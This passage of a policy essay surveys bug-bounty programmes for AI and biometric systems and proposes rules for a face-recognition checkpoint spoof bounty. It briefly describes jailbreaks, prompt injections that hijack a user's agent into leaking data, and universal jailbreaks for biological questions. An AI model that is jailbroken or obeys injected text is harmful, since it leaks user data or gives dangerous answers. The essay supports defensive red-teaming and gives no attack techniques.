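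Twitter could fix the problem easily because it had already begun showing most pictures uncropped. An airport that found a fault in its face matcher could not stop checking faces as easily. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* also criticised Twitter for opening a relatively unimportant algorithm and offering only $7,000 in prizes.

The US Defense Department adapted the idea to chatbots in 2024. It planned two bias bounties, and the first ran from 29 January to 27 February, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024). DefenseScoop's *Pentagon kicks off public bounty for biased chatbots* names ConductorAI, Bugcrowd and BiasBounty.AI as the department's partners. Participants needed no coding experience, and the department funded payments based on scores from ConductorAI and Bugcrowd, as HSToday reported.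 The department said the second bounty would follow soon but gave no date.

The first exercise began with open-source chatbots, so it could reveal little about systems the department was using. Its division of responsibilities is more useful for testing a checkpoint. The sponsor paid, outside firms did the scoring, and neither had built the chatbots.

### What AI companies pay for

The main AI companies' bounties for 2025 and 2026 mostly exclude isolated model errors. In October 2025, Google started a separate programme for flaws in its AI products, with rewards of up to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. It pays for security vulnerabilities and ways to abuse the products. SecurityWeek reported that it excludes:

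- jailbreaks, which get a model to break its safety rules
- prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that the model reads
- alignment issues, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended

Google still wants to hear about these problems, but it does not think a bounty is the right way to handle them.

OpenAI's safety bounty, launched in March, covers attacks in which somebody else's text hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful (OpenAI, 2026). The attack must work at least 50% of the time. Ordinary jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI may pay for other flaws that lead directly to harm if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps", which would be hard to identify for a diffuse weakness in a model.

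OpenAI and Anthropic pay for universal jailbreaks in the narrow field of biological threats. A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got answers to all five test questions from a fresh chat. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a continuing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000.

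In 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for verified universal jailbreaks of a safeguard it had not yet released, according to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Anthropic gives larger rewards for more detailed and accurate harmful answers, and it alone decides what qualifies. Participants may not publish a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

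Requiring success on several questions screens out most lucky results, but a bounty still needs a limit on attempts. Suppose a prompt has an independent 30% chance of getting past the safeguards on each of five questions. It will succeed on all five only 0.24% of the time, but someone who runs it 1,000 times has a 91% chance of succeeding on all five at least once.

These bounties cover the companies' own products, so a researcher who fooled an airport's face matcher could not claim from them.

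### A bounty for a checkpoint

A checkpoint bounty could combine the prizes that FaceTec offers with a required success rate and independent scoring. No public record shows that TSA or CBP has run one. A workable design might have these rules, with numbers chosen for illustration:

1. The agency builds a replica gate at a test facility, such as the one in Maryland, using the same camera, lighting, software version and threshold as a working gate. The passenger records are fictitious.
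2. Volunteers agree to let entrants imitate their faces. Each entrant receives photographs like those an impostor could find online, and the organisers destroy any masks afterwards.
3. The entrant describes the method in writing and gets a few practice attempts. The gate reveals only whether it would have opened.
4. In the scored trial, the entrant makes exactly 30 attempts, five against each of six volunteers. The organisers record every failure as well as every success.
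5. The entrant wins an award if at least six attempts succeed. The first example of a new type of attack earns the full amount, and a variation on a known type earns less.
6. The vendor repairs the system, and the organisers test it again.
7. The organisers publish the totals immediately, but withhold the method until the repair has passed its retest or a fixed deadline arrives.

As a control, the impostor should also try each volunteer's identity before the trial, without the mask or other disguise. If the gate opens, the two faces are too similar for the matcher to distinguish, and the organisers should choose a different volunteer. Because no volunteer accounts for more than five attempts, six successes must involve at least two volunteers.

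If attempts are independent, the required rate makes a large difference to who gets paid:

| True success rate of the attack | Chance of an award for one success in 30 | Chance of an award for six successes in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 0.003% |
| 10% | 96% | 7% |
| 20% | 99.9% | 57% |
| 30% | Over 99.9% | 92% |

The agency has to decide which attacks are serious enough to reward. An attack that works 10% of the time would usually earn nothing under this rule, although a smuggler with many customers might find it useful. The organisers could lower the requirement to four successes, or keep it at six and still send the vendor details of every attack that succeeded. OpenAI's 50% requirement would be too high for a border gate, where an attack that works one time in five would be alarming.

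Attempts with the same mask are not fully independent, so the percentages are approximate. An entrant with one good mask may succeed repeatedly against the same volunteer and fail against everyone else. The organisers should publish results for each volunteer, and spread the attempts over several days if small changes to the gate might affect the results. FaceTec's *Customer Internal Testing Guidance* likewise advises customers to record and label every attempt.

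Awards for new types of attack would discourage many entrants from bringing similar masks. Awards should also reflect the danger to the checkpoint. FaceTec pays more for film-quality masks than for cheap ones, which helps cover the entrant's costs, but a successful attack with a $5 print is more dangerous because more people could copy it. The agency could reimburse approved materials separately and base the award on how well the attack works and how easily others could use it.

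To pass the retest, the model must withstand more than a few repetitions of the winning attack. Even if 30 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be almost 10%, so the organisers should make many more attempts than in the original trial. They should include variations on the attack, because retraining may have taught the model to recognise only the original version, and repeat older attacks in case the new model has become worse at stopping them. They also need honest volunteers to check that the repair has not made the gate reject too many genuine travellers.

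The existing programmes each have some of these features. The government's identity rally uses a test facility, paid volunteers and prepared attacks, but it tests products for use on phones, and the organisers choose the attacks. FaceTec lets strangers devise the attacks but judges the results itself. The biological bounties have vetted entrants and fixed success criteria, but do not involve cameras or masks. The closest official endorsement comes from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Its *Remote ID Proofing Good Practices* (2024) recommends mandatory, recurring penetration tests, with spoof bounties as a supplement, and says that a bounty must reflect how people really use the product.

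### Cost, leaks and control

The trials would take relatively little time. At five minutes an attempt, 40 entrants would need 100 hours at the gate. A prize fund of $250,000 would equal what Congress authorised for the Hack DHS pilot, but the agency would also have to pay for volunteers, materials, staff and the replica. This would be poor value for a product with obvious weaknesses, which a laboratory could find for a fixed fee. The agency should therefore admit a product to the bounty only after it passes a laboratory test, as ENISA's order of priorities implies.

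A more serious objection is that the programme would teach people how to defeat a border gate. Vetting and confidentiality agreements reduce the risk, but entrants will still know any method that worked. Limiting what they can learn from the gate should help more. Kim and colleagues' attack on Amazon's service relied on similarity scores, which the replica would never show. With few practice attempts and only a yes-or-no answer, an entrant would have little chance to refine a weak attack. Some risk would remain, particularly from people who nearly succeed and leave with an idea for improvement. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how quickly the agency can repair its gates. If updates take two years to reach every airport, the agency should start with a few contracted testers and hold the wider bounty later.

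The vendor could also weaken the test by supplying a specially tuned system, disputing successful attempts or suppressing bad results. The organisers should take the software from a working gate and let an independent laboratory score the trial under rules everyone accepted beforehand. The government should pay the laboratory, because one that depends on vendors for business has a reason to please them. Tussy suggested in 2020 that NIST might take over managing spoof bounties, which would help with this problem. A vendor could still refuse to take part, so the agency would need to make participation a condition of its purchasing contracts.

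A government agency running the bounty may be as reluctant as a vendor to publish an embarrassing figure, as DHS's restrictions on the 2025 checkpoint audit suggest. The rules should therefore commit the organisers, before the first trial, to publishing the number of entrants, attempts and successes for each type of attack, though they could still withhold the methods.
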